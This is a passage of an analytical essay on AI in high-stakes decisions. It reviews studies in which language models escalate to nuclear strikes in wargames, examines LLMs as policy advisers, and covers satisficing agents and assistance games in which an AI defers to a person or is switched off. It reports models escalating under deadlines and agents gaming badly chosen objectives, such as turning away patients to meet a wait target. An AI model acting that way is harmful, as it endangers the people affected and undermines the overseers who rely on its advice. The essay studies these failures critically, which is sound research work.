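The deadline may not be the only cause. Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without one, and the scenarios with a deadline also had more alarming prompts. He told both models in the first-strike scenario that success required "decisive nuclear action", and he told them in the scenario about a plot against the government that they had to consider all options. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the rest of the scenario.

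### One question at a time

Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one action from a fixed list. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences about the stakes. They gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

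In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. Every model recommended a nuclear strike in less than 2% of its answers. They recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

On average across the models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may be appropriate.

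Raising the stakes had a smaller effect. The researchers added a sentence saying that the country's survival might be at risk and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change significantly in statistical terms for the other five models. The researchers always added the two sentences together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

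The models often changed their answers when given the same prompt again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Greater consistency did not always mean more restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear strikes most often.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

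Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models, while Jensen and colleagues find that the models' tendency not to recommend a strike is consistent with the taboo. Part of the difference comes from whether strikes are counted per game or per decision. Payne's average game lasted about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 1% chance of being a nuclear strike, a game of that length would have a 27% chance of including at least one.

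Counting strikes per game rather than per answer cannot explain the difference in results for GPT-5.2, the only model in both studies. It recommended a nuclear strike in less than 0.01% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. At that rate, it would launch a strike in fewer than 1% of games, even if every game lasted 40 turns. But it deliberately launched nuclear strikes in some of Payne's deadline games.

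The more likely explanation is that the games put GPT-5.2 in situations that single questions did not. By the time it launched a strike, it had often been losing ground for many turns to an opponent that kept escalating, and it was running out of time. Payne's games, though few, are therefore the more relevant test for a system that would manage a whole crisis. The benchmark is better evidence about a model that answers an official's question once.

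The studies agree that models differ and that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. In the benchmark, Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

### How a crisis differs from a flood

The system that planned Manhattan's seawall worked well because planners could measure the rising sea, change the wall before the danger arrived, and agree on what a flood would cost. Leaders in a nuclear crisis can't measure the danger as it grows or adjust their plans in time, and they face an opponent who reacts to what they do.

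An opponent in a nuclear crisis can exploit a model's predictability, unlike the rising sea that city planners prepare for. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the conflict reached a nuclear attack on a homeland military base, and the game ended after 19 turns. A developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would have thought the scenario fairly safe.

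The outcome also depends on what each model believes about its opponent. In the games without deadlines, other models learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back, so they pressed harder. In the deadline games, that expectation misled them. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to winning and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

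A planner could therefore easily misjudge the effects of threats. The opponent reduced its level of force after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. If a planner had assumed that threats make an opponent back down, a better search for the ideal threat would have made matters worse.

Learning from outcomes is much less useful when the harm is irreversible. A leader who orders a nuclear strike cannot undo it after seeing the result.

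There is also no record from which to estimate the odds that a crisis will lead to nuclear war. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that there have been no nuclear wars between states to observe. Suppose that the world has come through 20 (an invented number) serious nuclear crises without one. If the chance of war in each had been 0.1%, the chance of avoiding war in all 20 would be 98%. If it had been 3%, the chance would still be 54%. The record would fit both estimates, although one is 30 times the other.

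### Predicting people who learn

In *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence* (Ben-Haim, 2018), the founder of info-gap theory argues that more data would not remove this kind of uncertainty. His argument, which he takes from the economist G.L.S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper, has three steps:

1. What people do depends on what they know.
2. Nobody can know today what people will discover or invent tomorrow.
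3. Tomorrow's behaviour is therefore partly unpredictable today.

An engineer can use the laws of motion to guide a missile because those laws stay the same, whereas an adversary invents new tactics and tries to deceive anyone who studies the old ones. Ben-Haim accepts that analysts can learn many facts about human affairs, but he objects to choosing the policy with the best predicted result as if the prediction were reliable.

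In his example, the United States wants to limit Chinese power at sea and can give aid to either India's navy or its army. Aiding the navy has the better predicted result, but China might respond by building many more ships. Aiding the army would draw some Chinese spending away from the sea, which helps less but is less uncertain. If that smaller benefit is enough, a robust satisficer might choose the army.

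Ben-Haim also wants analysts to ask how wrong their knowledge could be before their conclusion changed. Before the Tet offensive of 1968, American intelligence saw unusual military preparations in Vietnam but believed the communist forces would not attack during the sacred Tet holiday. Without that one belief, the same evidence would have pointed to a possible major offensive. The official assessment therefore had little robustness, however plausible it was.

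Many of the benchmark answers would fail this test. On 57% of the escalation prompts, a model's recommendation changed at least once in five runs with the same facts. An official could not sensibly ask how much error in the intelligence such a recommendation would tolerate.

The Tet example is less convincing as a guide to action. Ben-Haim admits that it benefits from hindsight, and an analyst can reverse almost any assessment by dropping the right assumption. If she warned of an attack each time this was possible, leaders would soon ignore her. In a nuclear crisis they might strike first, which would be worse. An assessment has to be robust against false alarms as well as surprise.

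In the first-strike scenario, Claude wrote that its military intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start a war instead of preventing one. It began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won. In another game of the same scenario, Gemini had chosen strategic nuclear war by turn 4.

The argument from future discoveries shows only that nobody can predict human behaviour completely, so it might still be possible to predict it quite well for the next hour. The argument applies less to the opponents in Payne's games. A fixed language model can surprise its rival, but researchers can run it thousands of times to learn how it tends to behave, which they cannot do with a foreign leader. The games may therefore understate the uncertainty that a deployed system would face.

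### What a game without victims can show

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about language models but little evidence of how humans would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also suggest that the models escalate because of their training data. Books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts do not become training data.

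An official deciding whether to deploy a model wants data about that model, but it is harder to know whether the model would behave the same way outside the game. Nobody dies in a simulated war, and victory in Payne's game depends on territory, with no penalty for civilian deaths. A model optimizing for victory under these rules has a reason to escalate, so some of the escalation may reflect a badly chosen objective, which is a familiar way for an optimizer to fail.

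The results are still relevant even though Payne told the models what was at stake, because a real government would do that too. Frightened officials might well tell an AI adviser, perhaps wrongly, that the country faces destruction and has hours to act.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A refusal in a safety test is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse in a planning tool that describes the choice differently.

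RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a study of American nuclear strategy that gives a model more realistic material, including doctrine, historical cases and lessons from exercises with human players. The study is meant to explore possible crises, not predict them. Better material would make the simulations somewhat less artificial, but the model's information about the opponent would still be limited to what someone had written down.

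Deciding whether to deploy an AI requires comparing it with the people it would replace or advise, but there is little evidence for this comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares older language models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether the models or the experts would have launched nuclear weapons sooner.

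Neither of the 2026 nuclear studies includes human players. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts can disagree starkly, so a fair comparison would need many of them. Without that comparison, nobody can calculate the regret from using a model instead of a human adviser. Human leaders have avoided nuclear war since 1945, but this history is a poor substitute because they knew that the victims would be real. People playing Payne's game would not have that reason for restraint, and they might escalate more than they would in office.

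### What robust decision making would add

An analyst using robust decision making would treat the deadline, the stakes, the quality of intelligence and the type of opponent as separate uncertainties and vary them together. Payne's results for GPT-5.2 already cover some of these combinations. The figures are the range of the model's highest actions in each group of scenarios.

| What is at stake | No deadline | Deadline |
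|---|---|---|
| Territory, allies or resources | 125–450 | 450–950 |
| Survival of the country or government | De-escalated in early rounds | 725–1,000 |

The lower left entry comes from Payne's remark that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in early rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced the deadline. Accidents produced the figure of 1,000. The pattern suggests that the deadline matters more than the stakes, but this is tentative because there were so few games and their prompts differed so much.

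The benchmark has far more runs and changes one thing while keeping the rest of the scenario the same, but it does not vary the deadline, and no opponent responds. Touchent's even stricter experiment fixes the earlier rounds of a crisis and changes only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Changing one factor at a time can show that the factor matters, but it can miss a danger that appears only when several factors combine, as in the California water plan.

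A fuller study might use three deadlines, three levels of stakes, three qualities of intelligence and four opponents, which gives 108 combinations. Because language models give different answers to the same prompt, each combination needs many games. If 100 games include no nuclear strike, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. To be reasonably confident that it is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 games without a strike. They could then use scenario discovery to search for the combinations in which the model escalates most.

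The analysts should also vary the rules of the game. If the model stops escalating when higher escalation no longer wins territory, the problem is mainly the objective. If it still escalates, a better scoring rule will not make it safe. The analysts could also let accidents lower the level of violence, not just raise it.

*The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)*, by Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, describes a prototype simulator that flags strategies with a higher risk of escalation than people would expect, for reasons such as misperception and irrational decisions. It is not meant to find good strategies. *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (2022) similarly recommends using AI to help players understand adversaries who are uncertain or mistaken. Simulations in which a model faces only well-informed opponents leave out much of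 what makes a crisis dangerous.

Suppose such a study confirmed that a model is restrained until it is losing and time is short. An official could not simply approve it for crises without deadlines, because the opponent can impose one at any moment. Switching to human advisers at that point would leave them little time to understand the situation. This is a good reason to keep the model from recommending military action in any crisis, even if it behaved well in most of the games. The official could still let it draft wargame scenarios or sort the players' notes afterwards, because people can check that work before anyone acts on it. Panda and Reddie favour both uses.

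## Language models as policy advisers

Advice on housing, food supply or pandemics is much harder to check than a draft wargame scenario, because its results may take years to appear and usually have many other causes. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) argues that organisations will rely on language models for such problems even though nobody can verify that the models are good at them.

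He cites 2023 surveys in which a quarter of top executives already used AI tools at work, and some used language models for forecasting. Older forecasting aids are expensive and take a lot of training. An organisation may therefore adopt a chatbot because it is cheap and easy to use, with little regard for its accuracy.

### Too many combinations and too many unknowns

Pilditch has two reasons to doubt the advice. One is the number of combinations an adviser would have to consider. If there are n variables and variable i can be in any of kᵢ states, the number of possible worlds is

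N = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

He takes three variables with ten states each (computer hardware, regulatory policy and the rate of AI development) and arrives at 10¹²⁰ possible worlds. A computer checking a billion billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10⁹⁴ years to check them all.

But his own formula gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The larger figure seems to be the number of possible models of the problem. There are 100 combinations of hardware and policy, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways for a model to assign one of ten rates of AI development to each. His figure also includes 20 more ten-way choices for the other two variables.

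Having that many models makes good advice harder to give, but not impossible. Analysts who use robust decision making (RDM) already work with a sample of futures rather than every one. Pilditch also cites proofs that calculating with networks of probabilities is NP-hard, even approximately, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case, but advisers need one only for the cases they face. People face the same combinations, and Pilditch accepts that an AI adviser could be worth having even if it only did better than they do.

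His other reason is deep uncertainty. An adviser may not know which factors matter, and more computing power would not supply the ones she is missing. If her analysis leaves out half of the important factors, she can't correct for this by halving her confidence, because she doesn't know that half are missing, and the missing ones may all favor the same conclusion.

This argument applies to the models of 2026 as much as to those of 2024, and it will apply to their successors. It also applies to human advisers, so it is a good reason to distrust a confident long-range forecast from anyone. It does not help a minister choose between an economist and a language model.

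Pilditch's direct evidence is dated. He relies on a 2023 study in which GPT-4, now several generations old, forecast less accurately than people. Newer forecasting scores would not settle whether language models make good policy advisers either. As he points out, questions in forecasting tournaments have a deadline and a clear answer, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. The questions a housing minister faces often have no deadline or clear answer.

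### From hidden errors to misplaced trust

The "trap" in Pilditch's title is a feedback loop:

1. Results are slow and unclear, so nobody notices bad advice.
2. Because they see no errors, officials come to trust the model.
3. The organisation cuts back on human analysis, and its staff lose the skill to check the advice.
4. Developers make the advice more convincing, but not necessarily more accurate.
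5. Other organisations adopt the model to avoid falling behind.
6. Many organisations receive similar advice and make the same mistakes.
7. The mistakes spread into other areas, which makes the next problem even harder to understand.

To illustrate the first two steps, suppose a ministry believes its adviser is right 80% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. If only five decisions produce a clear result, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least four of them will turn out well and the ministry will see nothing wrong. If 100 decisions produced clear results, this adviser would almost never get 80 of them right.

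The sixth step matters even if the model is no worse than the advisers it replaces. Suppose ten governments face the same question, and each has its own adviser with an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong together is about one in ten million. If they share one such adviser, it is 20%. Both arrangements produce two mistakes on average, but when the shared adviser is wrong, no government tries something better. Pilditch imagines two neighbouring countries whose advisers both tell them to acquire the same piece of land, so that neither will back down.

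Pilditch did not measure any of these steps. The loop is plausible where feedback is poor, but it should be much weaker where results arrive quickly, as they do for a delivery company that uses AI to plan its routes. The loop also depends on the model being worse than its users believe. If the model is very good, their trust is justified, although they have no better evidence for it than users of a worse model would.

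Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, offers a partial way to judge advice without waiting for results. He points out that a good outcome doesn't prove that a decision was good, because luck also plays a part. Asking experts for the correct choices is expensive, and the answers depend on which experts one asks. He instead measures whether a system's choices fit together, using the formula

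P(choose option i) = exp(α uᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(α uⱼ)

where uᵢ is the expected utility of option i according to the system's own beliefs and values, and the sum runs over all the options. At α = 0 the system chooses at random. If two options are worth 0.6 and 0.4, a system with α = 10 picks the better one 88% of the time.

A ministry could use such a measure to detect an adviser whose choices are erratic, but not one that reasons consistently from a false belief. The measure's standard is expected utility, so an adviser that gave up some expected value for robustness might score badly for doing what info-gap theory recommends. Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and bets on urns, mainly to show that it works on real choices.

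### Questions that nobody can answer

A more modest requirement is that an adviser notice when a question has no determinable answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) includes questions written to test this, among them forecasts without precedent and problems about invented institutions. One question is which two powers will be first to sign a binding treaty on AI safety.

In an early screening, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large answered 36 of these questions. They disagreed on 25, all said "cannot be determined" on six, and all gave the same definite answer on five. Bogdan replaced those five because the agreement suggested that the models shared an assumption. Agreement can also mean that a question has an answer after all. In a later round, the models all agreed on a question about a fictional school of mathematics, and it turned out that they could solve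 it.

The main experiment used seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They answered 31 questions with no determinable answer and 14 with a definite one, such as multiplications and the odds of dice rolls. For the 31 questions, the prompt listed "cannot be determined" as an option. The models chose it 77% of the time when told to answer directly, but only 62% to 67% when told to reason first. On the questions with definite answers, reasoning lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

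The effect of reasoning varied a lot between models. The rate fell by nearly 40 points for Qwen2.5 14B, a mid-sized model, while the smallest model did better when it reasoned. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both did somewhat worse, but neither result was certain enough to rule out no effect. When Bogdan checked the finding by allowing the effect to differ between questions, the probability that reasoning did more harm on the unanswerable questions fell from nearly 100% to 93.5%, just below the study's preset standard of 95%.

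The scoring is also disputable because it counts every definite answer to the 31 questions as wrong, even though 20 of the questions are forecasts. An official who asks whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total trade by 2030 may find "probably not" more useful than "cannot be determined". A model that moves from the second answer to the first after reasoning is not obviously a worse adviser. It would be worse if it also dropped all mention of doubt, but the experiment scored only the final answer.

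In another respect the test was too easy, because the prompts gave the model the option of saying that the question could not be answered, which was the correct answer. Officials seldom mention that possibility when they ask a question.

### Questions with missing details

Officials also ask questions that leave out something important. A minister might ask whether a housing policy has worked without saying whether she means for tenants or owners, or over one year or ten. Researchers often call such questions ambiguous, but "underspecified" avoids confusion with ambiguity about probabilities.

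Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them underspecified. When asked whether a question was underspecified, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the underspecified ones. When asked the question itself, the models nearly always answered, and even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

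An organisation could therefore have a model check each question before answering it, but the older models raised many false alarms. Suppose a model flags 70% of the underspecified questions and half of the clear ones. About 65% of the questions it flagged in Su and Cardie's set would be underspecified, compared with 57.5% of the whole set. The check would have good coverage, but its density would be hardly better than if it flagged everything.

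Newer evidence is only a little more encouraging. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) reports that models sometimes responded to underspecified questions by asking for the missing detail. But when they answered anyway, they stated an assumption or mentioned the gap in only 27 of 471 answers.

Part of the problem may be that a model doesn't know a question has several possible answers. If it knows of only one film version of *Annie*, it has no reason to ask which version a question about the cast refers to. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) finds that larger, more capable models tend to recognize more of the possible answers, so this part of the problem should shrink as models improve.

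A model that advises on policy also needs to identify why it is uncertain. If a question is too hard for the model, the ministry can look for a better model or an expert. If the question has no single answer, a better model won't help, and people may need to settle what they want first. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tested whether models could make this distinction on more than 3,500 questions and found that even leading models struggled. Models with reasoning switched on were often worse at it.

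### Probabilities in words

Much of the evidence officials receive is expressed in words such as "likely" and "doubtful". In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models make the same choices when words replace numbers. They first had the models choose between lotteries with numerical odds. Then they worked out the probability each model attached to each phrase by having the model choose between, for example, a "likely" chance of a prize and a 70% chance of the same prize. If the model picked each option half the time, they took "likely" to mean 70%. Finally, they replaced the odds in the original lotteries with the closest matching phrases.

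When the odds were given in words instead of numbers, the models' choices became less consistent and their apparent attitudes to risk changed. Some of this may be because the rewritten lotteries were not quite the same as the originals. The researchers had to use the nearest available phrases and rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%, so phrases that meant 60% and 20% to a model would count as 75% and 25%. Even with the odds in numbers, two of the seven models had been hard to describe as having a stable attitude to risk.

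An official who has numbers can avoid this problem by giving them to the model. Under deep uncertainty, she may have only words, and the model's advice could then depend on whether her staff wrote "unlikely" or "doubtful".

### Tasks on which models decide well

Models do very well on some standard psychological tests of decision-making. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three of these tests. In one, players draw cards from four decks and have to learn which pay best in the long run. In another, a coin is hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and players bet on the colour of the box. In the third, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. On each test, most of the models did better than people and came close to the best possible results.

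| Task | What the player knows about the odds | When results arrive | How success is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four decks | Nothing at first, but can learn them | After every draw | Points |
| Ten boxes | The exact odds | After every bet | Points |
| Card sorting | Can work out the rule until it changes | After every card | Correct matches |
| Housing policy | Experts disagree | After years, if ever | People disagree |

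The deck test is meant to measure decisions under uncertainty, but a player who keeps drawing gradually learns the odds, which turns the uncertainty into risk. A housing minister cannot try the same policy 100 times in the same country. The results are good evidence that models can learn from fast feedback, but weak evidence of how well they would advise on a policy that a country will try once.

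The bets on the boxes also give reason to be cautious about the term "near-optimal". When six boxes were one colour and four the other, people staked about a quarter of their points, and they staked more as the odds improved. The two highest-scoring models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, staked around 90% whatever the odds.

Suppose a player has 100 points, wins or loses her stake, and has a 60% chance of winning. If she stakes 90, she ends up with 190 or 10, an average of 118. If she stakes 25, she ends up with 125 or 75, an average of 105. The large stake is better if she wants the highest average score. But if she needs at least 50 points to carry on, the large stake has a 40% chance of leaving her with too few, and the small one has none. Most finance ministers should choose the small stake, as a robust satisficer would.

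### Helping people build the model

Language models can also help with policymaking without recommending a policy. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) propose using a language model to help build the simulation that RDM needs, based on what residents, businesses and officials say about the problem in ordinary words.

The language model first picks out the parts of a simulation: the objectives, the possible actions, the uncertainties and how they affect one another. It then suggests how other groups might see the problem, combines the views into one description, and writes a program that analysts can run in standard RDM software. Researchers and the people affected check and correct its work at every step.

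Pei and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two hypothetical problems: the polluted lake that RDM researchers often use as an example, and a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. In both cases they got an acceptable program after a few rounds of correction. The lake result is weak evidence, because standard code for that problem is public and the model may have learned it in training. The electricity problem is a better test, since earlier researchers had programmed it in several different ways. Neither trial shows whether the method would help a real community that disagrees about a lake.

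This use of AI seems safer than asking for a recommendation, because people can inspect the simulation and then make the choice themselves. It could also bring in a factor that nobody involved had thought of. But people may stop looking for other factors once they have the model's list. If towns all use the same language model, they may all leave out the same danger, as in the sixth step of Pilditch's loop. A town could reduce this risk by asking people to write their own lists before they see the model's.

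### Accepting the assumptions first

An AI assistant that does recommend actions could still leave the decision to people. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* proposes an assistant that would block an action until people have committed to the assumptions behind it. The assistant would rely on a record, kept outside the language model, that marks each assumption as a draft, contested, committed or rejected. An expert could override the block, but the software would then log the risk.

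In Pilditch's example, a model wrongly predicts a pandemic and advises a government to cut itself off, and the country then runs short of a food it used to import. Under the proposal, officials would first have to accept the assumptions that a pandemic is coming and that the country can feed itself without trade. An agriculture official who contested the second assumption would stop the plan until someone had checked the food stocks.

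The software would handle disagreements according to their subject. If people disagree about goals, they reconsider the goals. If they disagree about causes, they look for evidence that would tell the explanations apart. If they disagree about how much evidence is enough, they negotiate a standard.

The paper illustrates its proposal with an imaginary physics student who scores 85% on routine exercises but can't explain Newton's third law. It predicts that teams using the proposed assistant would make decisions faster, and no worse, and would accept bad advice less often. Nobody has tested these predictions yet.

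The weak point is the list of assumptions. If the language model writes it, the software can block an action only for assumptions that the model listed, and models rarely state their assumptions unprompted. Asking for them as a separate task should help, since Su and Cardie's models recognised many more gaps when asked to look for them. Busy officials might also approve every assumption without reading it, so a signature is not enough to show that the approval was careful. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which the proposal cites, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions.

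### Stated confidence as a trigger

A much simpler method would be to have the AI system report its confidence and to withhold the system whenever that confidence is low. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this kind of signal predicts failure in long tasks. They had five models search the web for answers to difficult questions, taking up to 80 steps, and state their confidence from 0 to 100 at each step.

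The researchers measured each signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run shows more doubt than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. At the end of a run, stated confidence scored 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the signals based on the model's word probabilities scored above 0.60. Combining the signals did not help.

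This is probably because the models kept changing direction. In one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one clear change of approach. One model was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over the first four steps as it tried different searches, then rose to 95 when it found the right man. A rule that stopped runs when confidence fell to 60 would have ended this one before it succeeded.

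The table shows how such signals would perform on 1,000 tasks, of which the system fails 200. The first two rows assume that confidence follows bell curves of equal spread for failures and successes, and that the share of failures the threshold misses equals the share of successes it wrongly flags. The last row uses the rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, where models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

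| Signal | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence at the end | 154 | 185 | 77% | 45% |
| Best signal halfway through | 114 | 343 | 57% | 25% |
| A hedge in the answer | 49 | 89 | 25% | 36% |

Since 20% of the tasks fail anyway, the halfway signal adds very little. The signal at the end is much more useful, and Li, Yu and colleagues found that rerunning a task when final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it partway through. Rerunning suits a research assistant, because people can throw away a bad answer, but not an agent that has already cancelled a contract or closed a border by the time it reports low confidence.

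The good result also comes from questions with checkable answers. The model searching for the headmaster became confident because it found a page that matched the clues. No such page exists for a housing policy that a country has never tried, so a model can choose a plan and report high confidence without finding anything that confirms it. The trigger could also become less reliable with use. Su and Cardie suspect that models fail to report their uncertainty because training rewards answers that people find helpful. If an organisation withdraws a system whenever it reports uncertainty, its developer has one more reason to train it not to.

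A model's stated confidence is therefore not enough to decide whether to withhold it as a policy adviser. An organisation can reasonably treat low confidence as a reason to pause and reconsider, but it should not treat high confidence as permission to deploy the model. Before deployment, it would do better to rely on what it can find out without asking the model, such as how soon the results will arrive and whether the people affected agree on what counts as success.

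## Systems that aim for enough or hand back control

A developer might agree that optimizing is dangerous on some tasks but still object to withholding AI from those tasks. If a system does harm by pushing a faulty objective as far as it can, the developer could instead build one that stops at an acceptable result, or one that returns control to people when it is unsure. Researchers have designed both kinds in some detail.

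### Agents that aim for an acceptable range

An aspiration-based agent tries to bring a result into an acceptable range instead of making it as large as possible. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose user picks one or more quantities to measure and states which expected totals are acceptable. For example, the user might ask for ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each. The agent never combines the number of pieces and the cost into a single score.

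*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* sets out the procedure. At each step, the agent

1. uses its model of the world to calculate which expected totals it can still reach, and which it could reach after each possible action;
2. works out what it would have to aim for after each action;
3. picks one or more candidate actions that look fairly safe;
4. chooses among them at random, with probabilities that keep the expected total acceptable;
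5. observes the result and adjusts its aim for the rest of the task.

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the example of a robot butler that shops for apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which arrives before the market closes two thirds of the time. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The expected number of apples is therefore 0 if it stays at home, between 3 and 6 if it walks, and between 2 and 4 if it takes public transport.

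Suppose the household wants 2.5 apples on average. Several plans achieve this exactly.

| Plan | Chance of no apples | Chance of 3 apples | Chance of 6 apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk five times in six and buy one pack, otherwise stay at home | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| Take public transport, then buy one pack three times in four and two packs otherwise | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Walk five times in twelve and buy two packs, otherwise stay at home | 58% | 0% | 42% |

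A maximizer would walk and buy two packs every time. The aspiration-based agent can choose between plans, and its designers can use this freedom to make it safer. If they tell it to prefer predictable results, it will favour the first plan. If the household accepts any average from 2 to 3, the butler can walk every time and buy one pack.

Dima and colleagues suggest other safety criteria too. The agent could stay close to the way people usually do the task, or avoid situations in which it could throw its surroundings into disorder if it malfunctioned. They advise against always taking the action with the best safety score, since that would be another form of maximizing. Instead, the agent should choose partly at random, because a random adequate action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This argument is convincing for apples, but less so for a task such as winning a war,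 where many of the adequate plans may be harmful.

An upper limit on the range is important. An ordinary satisficer that needs at least 2.5 apples can still buy six. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a score that falls once an agent has gathered more than enough:

score = −|target − total reward|

An agent with this score has no reason to overshoot. But it still searches for the highest-scoring plan, so it can exploit a mistake in how people measure the reward.

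### What the guarantee covers

Dima and colleagues prove that their agent keeps the expected total in the acceptable range, provided that the range is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. A guarantee about the average may be enough for a household that shops every week and doesn't mind an occasional shortfall, but it means little for a decision that people make once. *Aspiration-based designs 2* gives the example of an agent asked to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature. If the agent used the all-or-nothing method in the last row of the table, it might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that made the average temperature right.

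The user can rule out some of this by also limiting the probability of particular events, such as a flood. But the agent estimates that probability with its own model, which may be wrong.

Suppose public transport actually reaches the market only one time in three. The second plan in the table then yields 1.25 apples on average instead of 2.5, while the first still yields 2.5. The two plans were equally good under the agent's guarantee, but an info-gap analyst would have noticed the difference. If the household needs at least two apples on average, the second plan fails once the chance of arriving drops below 53%, but no error about public transport can affect the first. Designers could add this kind of robustness to the safety criteria.

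A target range also doesn't correct a bad measure. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to keep the average wait in its emergency department between one and two hours. The agent could do this by turning away patients who take a long time to treat. An agent told to minimize the wait might turn away more of them, so aiming for enough may do less harm, but both agents would fail the patients they turned away.

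It is also unclear how to get this behaviour from a trained system. *Aspiration-based designs 1* assumes that people write the decision rule themselves, which excludes an agent that is a single trained network. It also leaves aside the possibility that the agent gets someone else to do the maximizing. In *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, agents that learned by trial and error showed promise on simple slot-machine problems but fell short in more complex settings.

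Under deep uncertainty, people may not know which results are achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that a learning agent keeps exploring if its standard is too high. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) proposes targets that adapt but have a fixed floor, with a cautious standby option when uncertainty is high.

### Assistants that ask first

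Other researchers would let the AI optimize but give it a reason to consult people. In an assistance game, the AI's only goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it learns from her choices. It can act at once, do nothing or defer to her. If it defers, she either approves the action or switches the AI off. The AI asks only when it expects asking to help, unlike an assistant that must wait for people to approve its assumptions.

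Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove when deferring is the AI's best choice.

| The person's judgment | AI is certain what she wants | AI is uncertain what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| She never makes mistakes | Deferring is as good as any alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes makes mistakes | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is sometimes optimal |

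An invented example shows why. Suppose an action would leave her either 10 points better off or 10 points worse off, and she can tell which 80% of the time. An AI that is certain the action is good expects 10 points from acting and only 8 from asking, because she will wrongly refuse one time in five. If the AI is only 60% sure the action is good, it expects 2 points from acting and 4 from asking.

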